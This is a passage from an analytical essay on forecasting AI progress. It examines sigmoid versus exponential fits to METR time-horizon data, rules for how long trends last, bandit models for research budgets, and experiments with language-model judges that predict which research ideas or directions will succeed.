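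In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid to 15 of these systems, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, less than six months before the end of the data and eight months before the paper. METR's team had also tried a sigmoid and reported a bend far in the future.

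The ceiling isn't stated, but a logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point. METR's estimates at the time were about an hour and a half for OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, and 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, from July. A curve passing between them would be at about 1 hour 40 minutes in early June, which implies a ceiling of roughly three and a half hours. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at about 2 hours 40 minutes, would already have reached more than three-quarters of that ceiling.

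Much of the disagreement with METR comes from how each team measured the error of its fit. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizon itself. A 10% error on a horizon of 160 minutes is 16 minutes, which adds 256 to the sum of squares, while a 10% error on a horizon of 5 minutes adds only 0.25. The few systems released in 2025 therefore determine almost the whole curve. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, where a 10% error counts the same for every system, so six years of steady doubling outweigh a few months of slower growth.

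The slowdown was also slight. The horizon rose from about 1.5 to 2.7 hours in the seven months between o3 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Doubling would have brought it to about 3 hours, a little over 10% more. One of the original study's main authors wrote for METR that the error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, and are wider for recent systems. Comparisons between systems are somewhat more precise because all of them attempt the same tasks, but not precise enough for a 10% shortfall to be strong evidence of a slowdown.

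Ge and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27 for their sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential, or typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. The comparison favours the sigmoid because they chose its parameters to minimise mean squared error, while METR chose its line to minimise a different quantity. The sigmoid also has an extra parameter. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that every result is in-sample, meaning that they judged each curve on the same data used to fit it.

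### A product of S-curves

The paper's other model is more interesting, because it gives a reason for a slowdown. It treats a system's horizon as the product of two technologies:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

"Base" means the underlying language model, and "reasoning" means the extra training that produces reasoning models. Each follows its own sigmoid over time. The sigmoids fitted to METR's data put the inflection point for base capability in November 2024 and forecast the one for reasoning for June 2026. The forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then levelled off.

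A product of S-curves can look exponential for a long time. Suppose a new technology arrives every two years and multiplies the horizon by ten before it levels off. The horizon then grows tenfold every two years on average, so it doubles about every seven months, the pace METR found. Each technology saturates, but the trend continues as long as the next one arrives on time. Data on the horizon alone can't show whether it will. Ge and colleagues agree that predicting this takes knowledge of the field, and leave it to others to judge whether a breakthrough as large as reasoning is coming.

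Their theorem describes a different kind of product, in which all the technologies are already growing exponentially at the start and level off one after another. With three technologies, the horizon first grows about 20-fold per unit of time, then 7.4-fold, then 2.7-fold, and then stops growing. On a logarithmic chart, this curve bends downwards from the first inflection point. METR's series didn't bend this way, so the theorem explains the later plateau better than the earlier steady growth. The formula the team fitted to the data doesn't have this problem, because reasoning adds nothing until it appears and can then speed growth up.

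### What METR measured afterwards

METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which was not in the data Ge and colleagues used, was 4 hours 49 minutes. This is above the implied ceiling of three and a half hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so that result alone couldn't rule out a plateau there. The table includes later estimates.

| System | Date | 50% time horizon |
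|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | at least 16 hours |

The first four figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which introduced a revised set of tasks. The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), and the last one comes from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026).

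The change of tasks complicates the comparison. It raised GPT-5's horizon by more than half, from about 2 hours 17 minutes, but Opus 4.5's by only about a tenth. If the ceiling rose by the same proportion as GPT-5's horizon, it would be about five and a half hours on the new set. METR then found, in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026), that recent values were too high and needed cuts of up to 20%. Even if the figure for Opus 4.6 still needed that cut, it would be nearly 10 hours. The plateau would have had to begin in early 2026, but the horizon instead rose well above the adjusted ceiling.

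The horizon also rose faster than METR's original trend. If it had doubled every seven months, it would have grown from 2 hours 40 minutes in November 2025 to only about three and a half hours by February. The two-part model's forecast was also too low, because it followed the same trend until July.

In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander ranks the sigmoid forecast first among predictions that put the bend in the wrong place, ahead of repeated predictions that solar power installations would level off and that birth rates would stop falling. He picked these cases because they failed, so they don't show how often such predictions come true. The essay also describes the airspeed record, which levelled off at about 3,500 km/h after several generations of engine.

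Ge and colleagues said their goal was to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to make a forecast of their own, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. Their narrower argument holds, since two reasonable ways of fitting the same curve to nearly the same data give very different dates for the bend, one in the past and one in the distant future. But the paper also claims that the data do not support exponential growth even over short periods, and data from the following months went against that claim.

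The new results don't show where the next bend is either. Refitting the same sigmoid must give a higher ceiling, because the data have passed the old one, and will probably give a later bend. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks and does not regard the figures it published for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 as robust. The series is therefore least precise at the end where a slowdown would first appear.

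The METR author explains that the long-run slope is more reliable than any single horizon because the tasks cover roughly a 10,000-fold range of lengths. Whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds hardly affects the slope. Finding a bend requires accurate horizons for the newest systems, and those depend on a small number of long tasks. The lengths of most of these tasks are estimates, because nobody timed a person doing them. If the estimates are systematically too high or too low, the apparent acceleration of 2025 could be partly an error.

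The horizon also depends on the kind of task. METR measures it on self-contained problems in software and research. Horizons for mathematics are fairly similar, but those for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter. A laboratory working on visual computer use rather than code could therefore be at a very different point on its curve.

Upward bends are equally hard to locate. A system able to do any task a person can would arguably have an infinite horizon, so growth should eventually become faster than exponential. In a forecasting model by the group AI Futures, changing the parameter for how quickly this happens can move the predicted arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050. The METR author says there is little data for setting this parameter.

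### How long a trend of unknown cause should last

If fitted curves can't date the bend, the trend's age might still give a rough estimate. Alexander's default is that a trend will last about as long again as it already has, though he recommends this only for people who don't trust any model of the process. Counting from 2019, AI progress had been rapid for seven years, so he expects about seven more and gives a 22% chance that the trend ends within two years.

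The reasoning assumes that the observer arrives at a random moment in the trend's life. The trend will last at least two-sevenths as long again as its current age if the observer arrives during the first seven-ninths of its life, and a random arrival does so 7/9 of the time. For a trend of age a, the usual formula is

chance of lasting at least r more years = a/(a + r)

With a = 7 and r = 2 this is 7/9, or 78%. In the record-draw model, the same formula gives the chance that, after a attempts, the next r produce no new record. Sandberg and colleagues also mention the rule and associate it with the astrophysicist Richard Gott.

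The formula belongs to a Pareto distribution, in which very long lifetimes are rare but not rare enough to ignore. Its median is seven more years, as Alexander says. Its mean is infinite, because the chance of lasting another r years shrinks so slowly that the sum never settles. The essay also says that the trend should last another seven years "on average", which is true of the median but not of the mean. A steeper Pareto distribution, with the formula raised to a power s, has a finite mean if s is above 1:

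| Power s | Chance of two more years (%) | Median years left | Mean years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 | 7.0 | infinite |
| 1.5 | 69 | 4.1 | 14 |
| 2 | 60 | 2.9 | 7 |
| 3 | 47 | 1.8 | 3.5 |

For the mean to be seven years, s must be 2, which raises the chance that the trend ends within two years from 22% to 40%. A budget based on expected returns would differ greatly between these rows, and the trend's age can't show which row is right. The age could even be irrelevant. If breakthroughs had a fixed 10% chance of stopping each year, a trend of any age would have an 81% chance of lasting two more years.

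Finished trends can't provide much of a test, because the rule will be right half the time for a stretch of any length if people apply it at random moments. For example, the record for matrix multiplication barely moved from 1990 to 2026. A prediction that the flat stretch would last at least as long again would have been right during the first 18 years and wrong during the last 18. But people seldom apply the rule at random moments. A trend attracts attention once it has become impressive, or when its latest results look disappointing, and either could make the moment later than average.

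The result also depends on the starting date chosen. If the trend began with AlexNet's victory in 2012, it was 14 years old in 2026, and the rule gives an 88% chance of two more years. If it began with OpenAI's first reasoning model in September 2024, it was about a year and a half old in early 2026, and the chance is 43%. METR's data give some support to the later date, since the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days in the January table, compared with about 196 days over the whole series. The rule is useful against a confident claim that a trend must end this year, but it depends too much on these choices to be used for setting a budget.

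### Borrowing from finished curves

Engineers who train neural networks face the same problem on a smaller scale. They try many settings and want to stop the bad runs after seeing only the start of each learning curve. They have an advantage over someone judging research directions because thousands of similar runs have already finished.

*Speeding Up Automatic Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Neural Networks by Extrapolation of Learning Curves* (Domhan, Springenberg and Hutter, 2015) combined 11 families of curves that rise and level off in different ways. It used them to estimate the probability that an unfinished run would beat the best accuracy so far, and stopped the run if that probability was low. This made the search for good settings about twice as fast. The method doesn't need to locate a run's exact ceiling, because it only has to establish that the ceiling is probably below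 the best accuracy so far.

In *Efficient Bayesian Learning Curve Extrapolation using Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Adriaensen, Rakotoarison and colleagues (2023) trained a network to make such forecasts in a single step. It learned from artificial curves, predicting the rest of each from its beginning, and was more than 10,000 times as fast as the older calculation. They tested it on 20,000 real learning curves from 53 datasets. Stopping runs based on its forecasts made the search two to six times as fast on 45 of the datasets.

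In both cases, researchers chose the families of curves based on what learning curves generally look like. The same calculation works if the expectations come directly from a collection of finished curves. Suppose a direction stands at 33 points today and its noisy record fits direction A and direction B from the opening example equally well. It will gain 4 points next year if it is like A and 17 if it is like B. If three out of four similar directions in the past turned out like A and the rest like B, the expected gain is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 17, or about 7 points.

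If another project reliably gains 9 points a year, a laboratory that looks only one year ahead will choose the other project. Over three years, a trial is the better choice. The laboratory funds the uncertain direction for a year, then switches if the gain was only 4 points:

- if the direction is like A, the total is 4 + 9 + 9 = 22 points
- if it is like B, the total is 17 + 17 + 13 = 47 points

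The average is about 28 points, compared with 27 for the reliable project. The trial is worthwhile if more than one in five similar directions turn out like B. The laboratory can decide without knowing where this direction's bend is, provided it has a fair estimate of how often such directions keep rising.

Such an estimate is much harder to make for research directions than for training runs. Few directions have clearly ended, the effort spent on them is seldom recorded, and a list of well-known ones leaves out most of the failures. The right comparison group is also debatable. A new way of training language models could be compared with earlier training methods or with any software technique in its third year, and the two groups could have very different ceilings. The estimate also depends on which families of curves are included. If all of them rise and level off only once, the calculation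 assigns almost no probability to a plateau followed by a second rise, however often that happens in research.

Knowing the ceiling from an independent source helps more than having additional early data. If progress in a research direction is logistic, a score of 33 is past the inflection point when the ceiling is 40 but before it when the ceiling is 100. A laboratory might learn the ceiling from physics, from an audit of a benchmark's answers or, as in matrix multiplication, from a theorem about the method.

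### Dividing a budget while the returns change

Computer scientists study this kind of choice as a multi-armed bandit, named after a row of slot machines with unknown payoffs. A player has to divide a limited number of pulls between trying the machines and profiting from the best one. In the standard version, each machine's average payoff stays the same, so the player's estimates improve with every pull. In research, however, working on a direction changes what the next year of work will bring.

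In a rotting bandit, a machine's payoff falls the more often someone plays it. If the player knows the next payoff of each machine, the best strategy is to take the largest one every time. No later payoff on a machine is larger than an earlier one, so this strategy collects the largest payoffs overall. When payoffs are noisy, the player has to estimate them from past results, and old results make the estimate for a worn-out machine too high. *Rotting Bandits* (Levine, Crammer and Mannor, 2017) therefore averages only the most recent results. A shorter window makes the average follow the decline more closely but also makes it noisier.

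Always funding the direction with the largest next gain suits the upper half of an S-curve but fails on the lower half. Suppose a laboratory has two directions, A and B, which both start at 3 points. It can fund only one each year, it knows what each would gain next, and the unfunded direction makes no progress. A would gain 4, 8, 10, 8, 4 and 2 points in its first six funded years, and B would gain 3, 5, 9, 13, 17 and 17. The laboratory would fund A for five years and B in the sixth, for a total gain of 37 points. Funding B throughout would have gained 64. The strategy passes over B for five years because B's next gain stays at 3 points until the laboratory funds it.

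Rising bandits model payoffs that improve with use. In *Stochastic Rising Bandits*, Metelli, Trovò and colleagues (2022) assume that each machine's payoff rises with every pull, but by no more than it rose the time before. Extending a machine's latest increase in a straight line therefore gives an upper limit on its future payoff. A player can safely drop a machine whose limit is below another's current payoff.

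An S-curve breaks this assumption in its early years. Suppose the payoff is the score itself, as it is for a company that sells the current version of its system every year. After two years of work, A has 15 points and just gained 8, and B has 11 points and just gained 5. Extending these gains for four more years gives limits of 47 for A and 31 for B. A's true score after six years is 39, which is below its limit, but B's is 67, more than twice its supposed maximum. A player who trusts the limits drops B for good after four years, when A reaches 33 and passes B's limit.

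Measuring progress in log-odds removes this error. B's odds double every year, so a straight-line extension after two years gives the correct 67 points. With an assumed ceiling of 100, the same extension for A gives about 84, far above its true 39. The player no longer drops B on false grounds, but still prefers A until A's growth visibly slows. The log-odds scale also doesn't help with a direction whose underlying ability speeds up, for instance because early results make later experiments easier.

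A minimum trial period protects slow starters more directly. B's yearly gain overtakes A's in the fourth year, so a laboratory that funded both directions for four years before comparing gains would choose correctly. With ten slow starters, the same policy would require 40 years of funding in total, and most of them might never speed up. A two-year trial would halve the funding, but B would still look worse than A when it ended.

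## What experiments with learned judges show about recognising a flattening direction

Learned judges can already pick the more successful of two research ideas far more often than chance. They can do this without recognising a flattening direction, because the better idea usually gets better results on both the steep and the flat part of a curve. The laboratory in the opening example needs a judge that can also detect when gains are about to shrink.

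### Judges that compare two ideas

Three teams trained language models on pairs of past ideas with known outcomes. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) took its pairs from conference papers. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) took its pairs from the leaderboards on Papers With Code. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used citation counts.

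| Team | The winning idea has | Training pairs | Test pairs | Accuracy before training (%) | Accuracy after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Better results on most benchmarks in a paper | 6,000 | 1,585 | 51.9 | 77.0 |
| Mule and colleagues | A better result on one benchmark | 10,619 | 869 | 20.1 | 77.1 |
| Tong and colleagues | More citations | 720,341 | 1,000 | 69.7 | 82.7 |

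All three teams showed each pair in both orders and counted an answer as correct only if the judge chose the right idea both times. A judge that guessed at random each time would score 25%, and one that guessed at random but chose the same idea in both orders would score 50%. Low scores before training partly reflect judges changing their choice when the order changed.

Wen and colleagues paired ideas only from the same paper, so that both had been tested under similar conditions. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on such pairs and gave it summaries of related papers from a search tool. Every test pair included at least one idea published after the model's knowledge cutoff of 1 June 2024, and the search covered only earlier papers.

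The system also did better than specialists on a small sample of 45 pairs from language processing, getting 29 right while the majority vote of five experts got 22. On 33 pairs from unpublished projects, it got 21 right. Someone guessing on every pair would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this result is encouraging but not conclusive.

The label records which idea won on more benchmarks, but not by how much or what the next round of work achieved, so a judge can succeed at this task without knowing a direction's stage. Accuracy was about the same whether the newer idea had won, the older one had won, or the two had appeared within three months of each other, which is good evidence that the judge doesn't simply favour new ideas. The team removed dates from the descriptions, but a judge would need them to assess a direction's stage.

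Mule and colleagues trained Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, and it beat the much larger GPT-5, which scored 61.1% without this training. However, their main test split the ideas on each leaderboard at random within each period, so training and test ideas came from the same years. The judge could therefore learn which families of methods had done well on a benchmark and apply that to the remaining entries, but a laboratory judging ideas for next year has no results from that year to learn from.

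The same model scored only 45.7% on 705 pairs from 2024 onwards in other fields, such as speech synthesis and the prediction of molecular properties. GPT-5 scored 46.0%. The fields, the period and the way of choosing pairs all changed at once, so the drop can't be attributed to the passage of time alone.

The choice of pairs also removed much of the evidence about flattening. In the main dataset, the closest pairs differed by about 0.8 to 1.2 standard deviations of the scores on their leaderboard. Successive records on a flattening benchmark would usually be too close together to be included.

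The judges may also have learned to prefer the newer idea, a shortcut that works as long as the record keeps rising, whether by ten points a year or by a tenth of a point. On the pairs with the widest gaps, most of the trained models did much better when the newer idea had won. Mule and colleagues suggest that recent ideas are often stronger. One model's explanations for its choices called an idea "more recent" when the descriptions contained no dates.

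### What matching on field and year removes

Tong and colleagues drew their pairs from 2.1 million papers on the preprint server arXiv. The papers in each pair were from the same subcategory and had similar dates, and the more cited one had to lead by at least 8 citations and 30%. The judge's input consisted of titles, abstracts and publication dates. Its reward in reinforcement learning was 1 for a correct choice and 0 otherwise.

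Matching prevents the judge from scoring well just by learning which fields and years attract many citations. It also removes most of the information about stage. To see why, suppose the logarithm of a paper's citation count is a sum of three parts:

log citations = merit + stage + luck

Here "stage" is the effect of where the field stood on its curve when the paper appeared. Two papers from the same field and date share this term, so subtracting one from the other gives

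difference = (merit₁ − merit₂) + (luck₁ − luck₂)

For example, if a boom triples all citations in a field, a pair of papers with 60 and 20 citations becomes a pair with 180 and 60, and the right answer is still the first paper. The boom does affect which pairs enter the dataset, because a pair with 9 and 3 citations is too close to qualify but a pair with 27 and 9 is not.

The subtraction removes only what the two papers share. An arXiv subcategory such as machine learning contains many research directions, and subtracting papers from different directions leaves an extra term, topic₁ − topic₂, which includes each topic's size and citation habits as well as its stage. In the invented example below, every later paper on a topic has the same small chance of citing a given paper.

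| Later papers on the topic | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic X, shrinking | 400 | 300 | 200 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Topic Y, growing | 100 | 200 | 400 | 700 | 1,400 |

The paper on the shrinking topic has more citations after one, two and three years, and the paper on the growing topic overtakes it only in the fourth. Which paper the label favours therefore depends on when the citations are counted.

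In its most impressive test, the citation judge scored 83.1% on 904 pairs of papers from 2025, although its training papers ended in 2024. Tong and colleagues counted the citations for this test on 22 July 2026, between about 7 and 19 months after publication. In the example, counting citations this early would reward a judge for choosing the shrinking topic. The test shows that the judge's skill carries over to new papers, but it can't show that the judge recognises a topic that has yet to peak.

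Tong and colleagues also ran stricter comparisons, using 245 pairs of papers matched by the similarity of their titles and abstracts, and another 541 pairs matched by author, subcategory and quarter of publication. Training raised the accuracy of their two Qwen3 models by 8.3 to 11.8 points on these sets, compared with 13.0 and 19.2 points on the main test. Part of the gain on the main test may therefore have come from telling popular topics from unpopular ones, though the stricter pairs may also have been harder for other reasons. Closer matching gives better evidence that the judge recognises merit within a topic, but less evidence about whether it recognises the stage a research direction has reached.

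A direction's stage could still affect closely matched pairs if it favours one kind of paper over another. For example, a paper introducing a method might attract more citations in a young direction, while a careful comparison of methods might attract more in a crowded one. The judge sees publication dates and could learn such a pattern. In one published example, the judge weighed "citation momentum" in its explanation and predicted that work on optimisation algorithms would last longer than work on data pipelines. But a single explanation doesn't show that the judge relied on this reasoning, and the accuracy figures don't distinguish such reasoning from a preference for better papers.

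### TasteVal and the shape of a run

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests something closer to daily research, using eight open-ended tasks such as selecting training data for a language model. The AI system under test proposes an experiment, a separate coding agent carries it out, and the system uses the result to choose the next one. Each run can use up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor. The coding agent is always Claude Opus 4.8, so differences in results should come from the choice of experiments.

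The systems received no training as judges. Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models, generally with six runs per task, and compared them with 24 human experts who worked under the same limits. Their main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = GPU-hours the best human attempt needs for a score / GPU-hours the model needs for the same score

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.30 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its final score was only 1.14 times the experts', on a scale where a deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the best human attempt scores 1. The multiplier corresponds to matching the experts' final score after about 17 hours, so the remaining 23 hours added only 14% of that score, as one would expect if gains shrink within a run.

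The results of weaker models also give a rough picture of the human curve. A multiplier of 0.5 means that the experts needed 20 of their 40 hours to match the model's final score. The table combines the multipliers and final scores that Jaffe and Sherburn report.

| Model the experts matched | GPU-hours the experts needed | Score reached |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5 | 4.8 | 0.53 |
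| GPT-5.4 | 8.4 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.2 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16.0 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.5 | 18.8 | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.0 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 23.6 | 0.92 |
| End of the experts' budget | 40.0 | 1.00 |

The experts reached about three-quarters of their final score in the first 20 hours, so the second 20 hours added roughly a third as much as the first. This is a reconstruction from averages over runs and tasks, and it is possible that no single run followed it. The individual figures are also very uncertain. For Opus 4.7, the 95% interval on the multiplier corresponds to a range of 11 to 38 hours. The scale may also cause part of the flattening.

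Jaffe and Sherburn also plot scores against GPU-hours and give one direct measure of late progress, the share of runs that improved their chosen solution after 30 hours. That share was 21% for GPT-5 and 43% for Claude Fable 5.1. Under the record-draw model, if experiments were independent draws, each using the same share of the budget, the best one would fall in the last quarter of the budget 25% of the time. GPT-5 was close to that figure, while Fable 5.1 was well above it. Fable 5.1 may have learned more from its earlier experiments, or it may have saved its most ambitious ones for the end. The percentages count improvements but not their size, so they don't show how quickly Fable 5.1's gains shrank.

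None of this required a model to recognise that a direction was exhausted. Every participant was instructed to use the whole budget, so nobody had to decide whether further work was worthwhile. The research problem was also fixed. A model could switch approaches within a task, which is a smaller version of the laboratory's choice, but TasteVal doesn't score those decisions separately.

In their first experiment, the strongest human participants measured how much results varied between repeated runs, and they later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. Without such a check, a series of lucky results can look like progress on a curve that has already flattened.

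Experts also cancelled 5.4 experiments per run on average, compared with 0.6 for Fable 5.1. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 think longer between experiments, it began to write down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping an experiment early. Its compute efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, but the confidence interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes 1, which would mean no change.

### Predicting the next score

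A separate test in TasteVal asked models to predict the result of an experiment before seeing it. Jaffe and Sherburn took 1,173 experiments from 120 runs on four of the tasks. The model saw the task, a description of the next experiment, and the descriptions and scores of the earlier ones. They measured its error relative to how much scores had been changing:

scaled error = |predicted score − actual score| / average change between earlier consecutive scores

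They capped each error at 2 so that a few wild predictions couldn't dominate the average. Predicting the last score again gave an average error of 0.608, and predicting the best score so far gave 0.561. To estimate the unavoidable error, they reran 24 of the experiments nine times each, which put the minimum at 0.211 or higher. The latest models closed about half the gap between the last-score baseline and this minimum, reaching an error of about 0.41.

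The models therefore predicted results clearly better than a forecast of no change. But this average can't show whether they foresaw a slowdown. Suppose a run has scored 60, 70, 78 and 84, so the average change is 8. If the next score is 86, the no-change forecast is off by 2, which is an error of 0.25 when divided by the average change. If the next score is 92, the error is 1. Because the no-change forecast does best when progress flattens, a model could beat it overall by predicting well early in each run, when scores change more, and still miss the slowdown.

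The direction of the errors would be more informative, because a model that failed to foresee the slowdown would tend to predict scores that were too high late in a run. Jaffe and Sherburn report one average per model, without separating early experiments from late ones or overestimates from underestimates. Their logs should contain the data for this comparison.

Even an accurate answer would solve only part of the problem. The model was given the next experiment and could often infer its score from a similar experiment earlier in the run. A laboratory setting next year's budget needs to forecast the best result from all the experiments its staff will propose, before it knows what they are.

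### Agreement with other researchers

Some tests use researchers' choices as the standard, so they test recognition of a direction's stage even less directly. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave AI agents the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025 and asked them to write proposals. They compared more than 90,000 proposals with papers that researchers published in 2026, using how closely those papers matched one another as the human level. The agents reached about 26% of the human level in the literature they cited and 18% in their ideas. The human level is itself low, at 13.6% for ideas in machine learning systems.

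An agent can score well by following researchers into a flattening direction, so a high score doesn't show that it judged returns correctly. One version of the test gave agents each topic's and method's share of the papers from 2025, which is evidence that would help in judging a direction's stage. Seeing these shares changed how widely the proposals spread much more than how closely they matched later papers. Because the shares covered only one year, they showed which topics were crowded but not which were growing.

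Anthropic's TASTE, also from 2026, tests how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that it scores the answers against experts' preferences, so it doesn't test whether the proposals worked. Zhong and colleagues cite it as evidence that models are still worse than experts at comparing proposals. A judge trained on such preferences would learn the experts' mistakes as well as their insights about which directions are finished.

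### The records a judge of stage would need

None of these experiments gave a judge the full history of a research direction. The proposals below for what such a judge would need are therefore inferred from the causes of flattening and have not been tested.

The judge would need dated attempts, including failures. Suppose two directions each produced two new records last year, one from 10 attempts and the other from 200. A list of records makes them look equally productive, but the second probably has far fewer easy improvements left. Each date must be when the attempt took place, because authors may publish a result a year later or not at all.

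The record of each gain should include the researcher-time and compute behind it, so that the judge can tell whether a direction is short of ideas or short of staff. The total budget alone would be too coarse, because if half the staff spent the year building a better test, the direction's gain per researcher would fall even though its ideas were as good as before.

The judge would also need outside evidence about the ceiling, including which methods any proven limit covers. It could then use the spread among the top results to interpret a pause, because closely bunched scores suggest saturation if they are near the ceiling and stagnation if they are well below it. It would need repeated runs of the same system too, because a one-point gap means little when repeated runs differ by two points.

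Training runs and small contests come closest to supplying all this. TasteVal's runs record every experiment with its cost and score, and some include failed and cancelled attempts. Prime Intellect's speedrun logs are another possible source. A judge could learn from such records how gains shrink over 40 hours or a few months of tuning. It is unknown whether the lesson would carry over to a ten-year research programme, especially as the logs would include few cases in which a new kind of method ended a plateau. None of the 540 TasteVal solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained an invented component.

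### A test that keeps the direction fixed

The subtraction that hides stage in matched pairs can also isolate it. Tong and colleagues kept the field and date fixed and varied the paper. A test of stage should keep the direction fixed and vary the date. If a direction's next gain is the sum of its lasting merit, its stage and luck, then comparing dates 1 and 2 gives

difference in next gain = (stage₁ − stage₂) + (luck₁ − luck₂)

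The judge would see everything researchers knew about one direction at each of two dates, and would say which date came before the larger gain for a similar amount of effort. Because both dates concern the same direction, its overall merit would not help the judge choose between them, and a judge that gives each direction one fixed rating could do no better than guess.

In the opening example, direction A gained 10 points in the year after year 2 and 4 points in the year after year 4. Direction B gained 9 and 17 points over the same two years, so the right answer is the earlier date for A and the later date for B. The test would need roughly equal numbers of both kinds of case, or a judge could do well by always choosing the earlier date. It should also include plateaus that ended in a burst, which occurred in many of the record series that Ott and colleagues collected.

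Better hardware may speed up every direction at once, and this effect doesn't cancel out when the snapshot dates differ. Testers could correct for it by subtracting the average change in other directions over the same period. They should also choose the dates by the calendar, because snapshots taken only when a direction sets a record would miss the long waits without one.

A laboratory also needs to know how large the next gain will be, so the judge should forecast it at several dates. The table shows three simple forecasts for directions A and B at years 2, 3, 4 and 5.

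| Forecast of the next year's gain | Average error for A (points) | Average error for B (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No gain | 6.0 | 14.0 |
| Same gain as last year | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| The direction's true average gain, at every date | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The last row describes a judge that has exact information about how good each direction is on average but none about its stage. Its forecasts are no better than repeating last year's gain. A judge would have to beat both of these forecasts, as well as a fitted S-curve and the average course of similar directions, to show that it recognises stage. Testers should report errors separately for directions that were speeding up and those that were slowing down, because a judge that always predicted a slowdown might look good on a sample of mature directions.

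The judge should give a range or a set of probabilities, since a direction with an even chance of gaining 0 or 20 points is a different investment from one that reliably gains 10. Each forecast also has to assume a particular level of effort. If a team doubles in size after the forecast, a larger gain than predicted doesn't show that the judge's assessment of the direction was wrong.

The number of directions matters more than the number of snapshots, because twenty snapshots of ImageNet would mostly repeat the same history. Distinguishing a judge that is right 65% of the time from one that guesses takes about 85 independent pairs, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each direction supplies one pair, the experiment needs detailed records of effort and failure for about 85 directions.

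### Later knowledge in the training data

A historical test is easy to contaminate. Text from 2025 covers ResNet and transformers, so a model trained on it can recall what followed AlexNet instead of predicting it. Telling the model that the date is 2013 doesn't remove that information. The problem is worse for whole directions than for single ideas, because a useful history covers many years, most of them before the model's training cutoff.

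The judges' training can also add hindsight. Tong and colleagues used citation counts from 2025 to label papers, some of them many years old. These labels are reasonable for teaching a judge what lasting work looks like, but a judge trained on them and then tested on a field as it stood in 2015 would already have learned which of that year's papers became important.

Two of the teams took precautions against models seeing the results in advance. Wen and colleagues tested ideas that postdated the model's knowledge and blocked later papers from the search. Tong and colleagues checked 194 pairs of papers published between September and December 2025, after the release of their base models. Their larger Qwen3 model scored 81.4% on these, compared with 83.4% on papers from January to July, so direct memory of the papers can't explain most of its accuracy. A similar comparison would work for directions,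 using forecasts from before and after a model's training ended.

An older model may be too weak to provide a good test of earlier periods. When Wen and colleagues trained GPT-3.5, whose knowledge ended in September 2021, on the same 6,000 pairs, its accuracy rose only from 45.0% to 53.7%. They suspect that it lacked both reasoning ability and knowledge of recent research. A poor result from an old model therefore wouldn't show that the task is impossible. Testing a newer model on those periods wouldn't solve the problem, because a good result wouldn't show foresight.

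Removing the names of methods and people would make a direction harder for the judge to recognise, but it would also remove technical details that the judge needs to estimate a ceiling. It would not add the failures that are missing from collections of well-known directions. The cleanest test is to record forecasts now and compare them with results a year or more later.

### Forecasts that change the funding

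Testing a judge's forecasts against later results removes hindsight, but the forecasts can make themselves come true if laboratories act on them. For example, suppose ten equally good directions would each gain 10 points in a year with funding and 1 point without. A judge rates five of them highly at random, and a laboratory funds those five. A year later, each funded direction has gained more than each unfunded one, so the judge's random ratings have ranked all 25 of these pairs correctly.

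Measuring gain per unit of effort helps, but it isn't enough if a direction needs a minimum amount of funding to make any progress. If every laboratory used the same judge, there might be no competitor left to show that an abandoned method still had potential, as competitors did in the disk-drive industry.

Citation-based judges could reinforce their own predictions in a similar way. Tong and colleagues used one of their judges to train a second model that proposes research ideas. They gave the second model highly cited papers from 2025 as starting points and rewarded it for ideas that the judge predicted would attract more citations than its other ideas. Three other language models rated the trained model's ideas above the original model's in 81.5% of cases, but nobody carried out the proposed experiments.

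The instructions for these comparisons left out publication dates and told the judge to assume that both papers appeared at the same time. The training therefore did not directly encourage the second model to favour directions with more room for progress. If many researchers followed its proposals, popular topics would receive more papers and citations, and training a judge on the next year's data would reinforce the same preferences.

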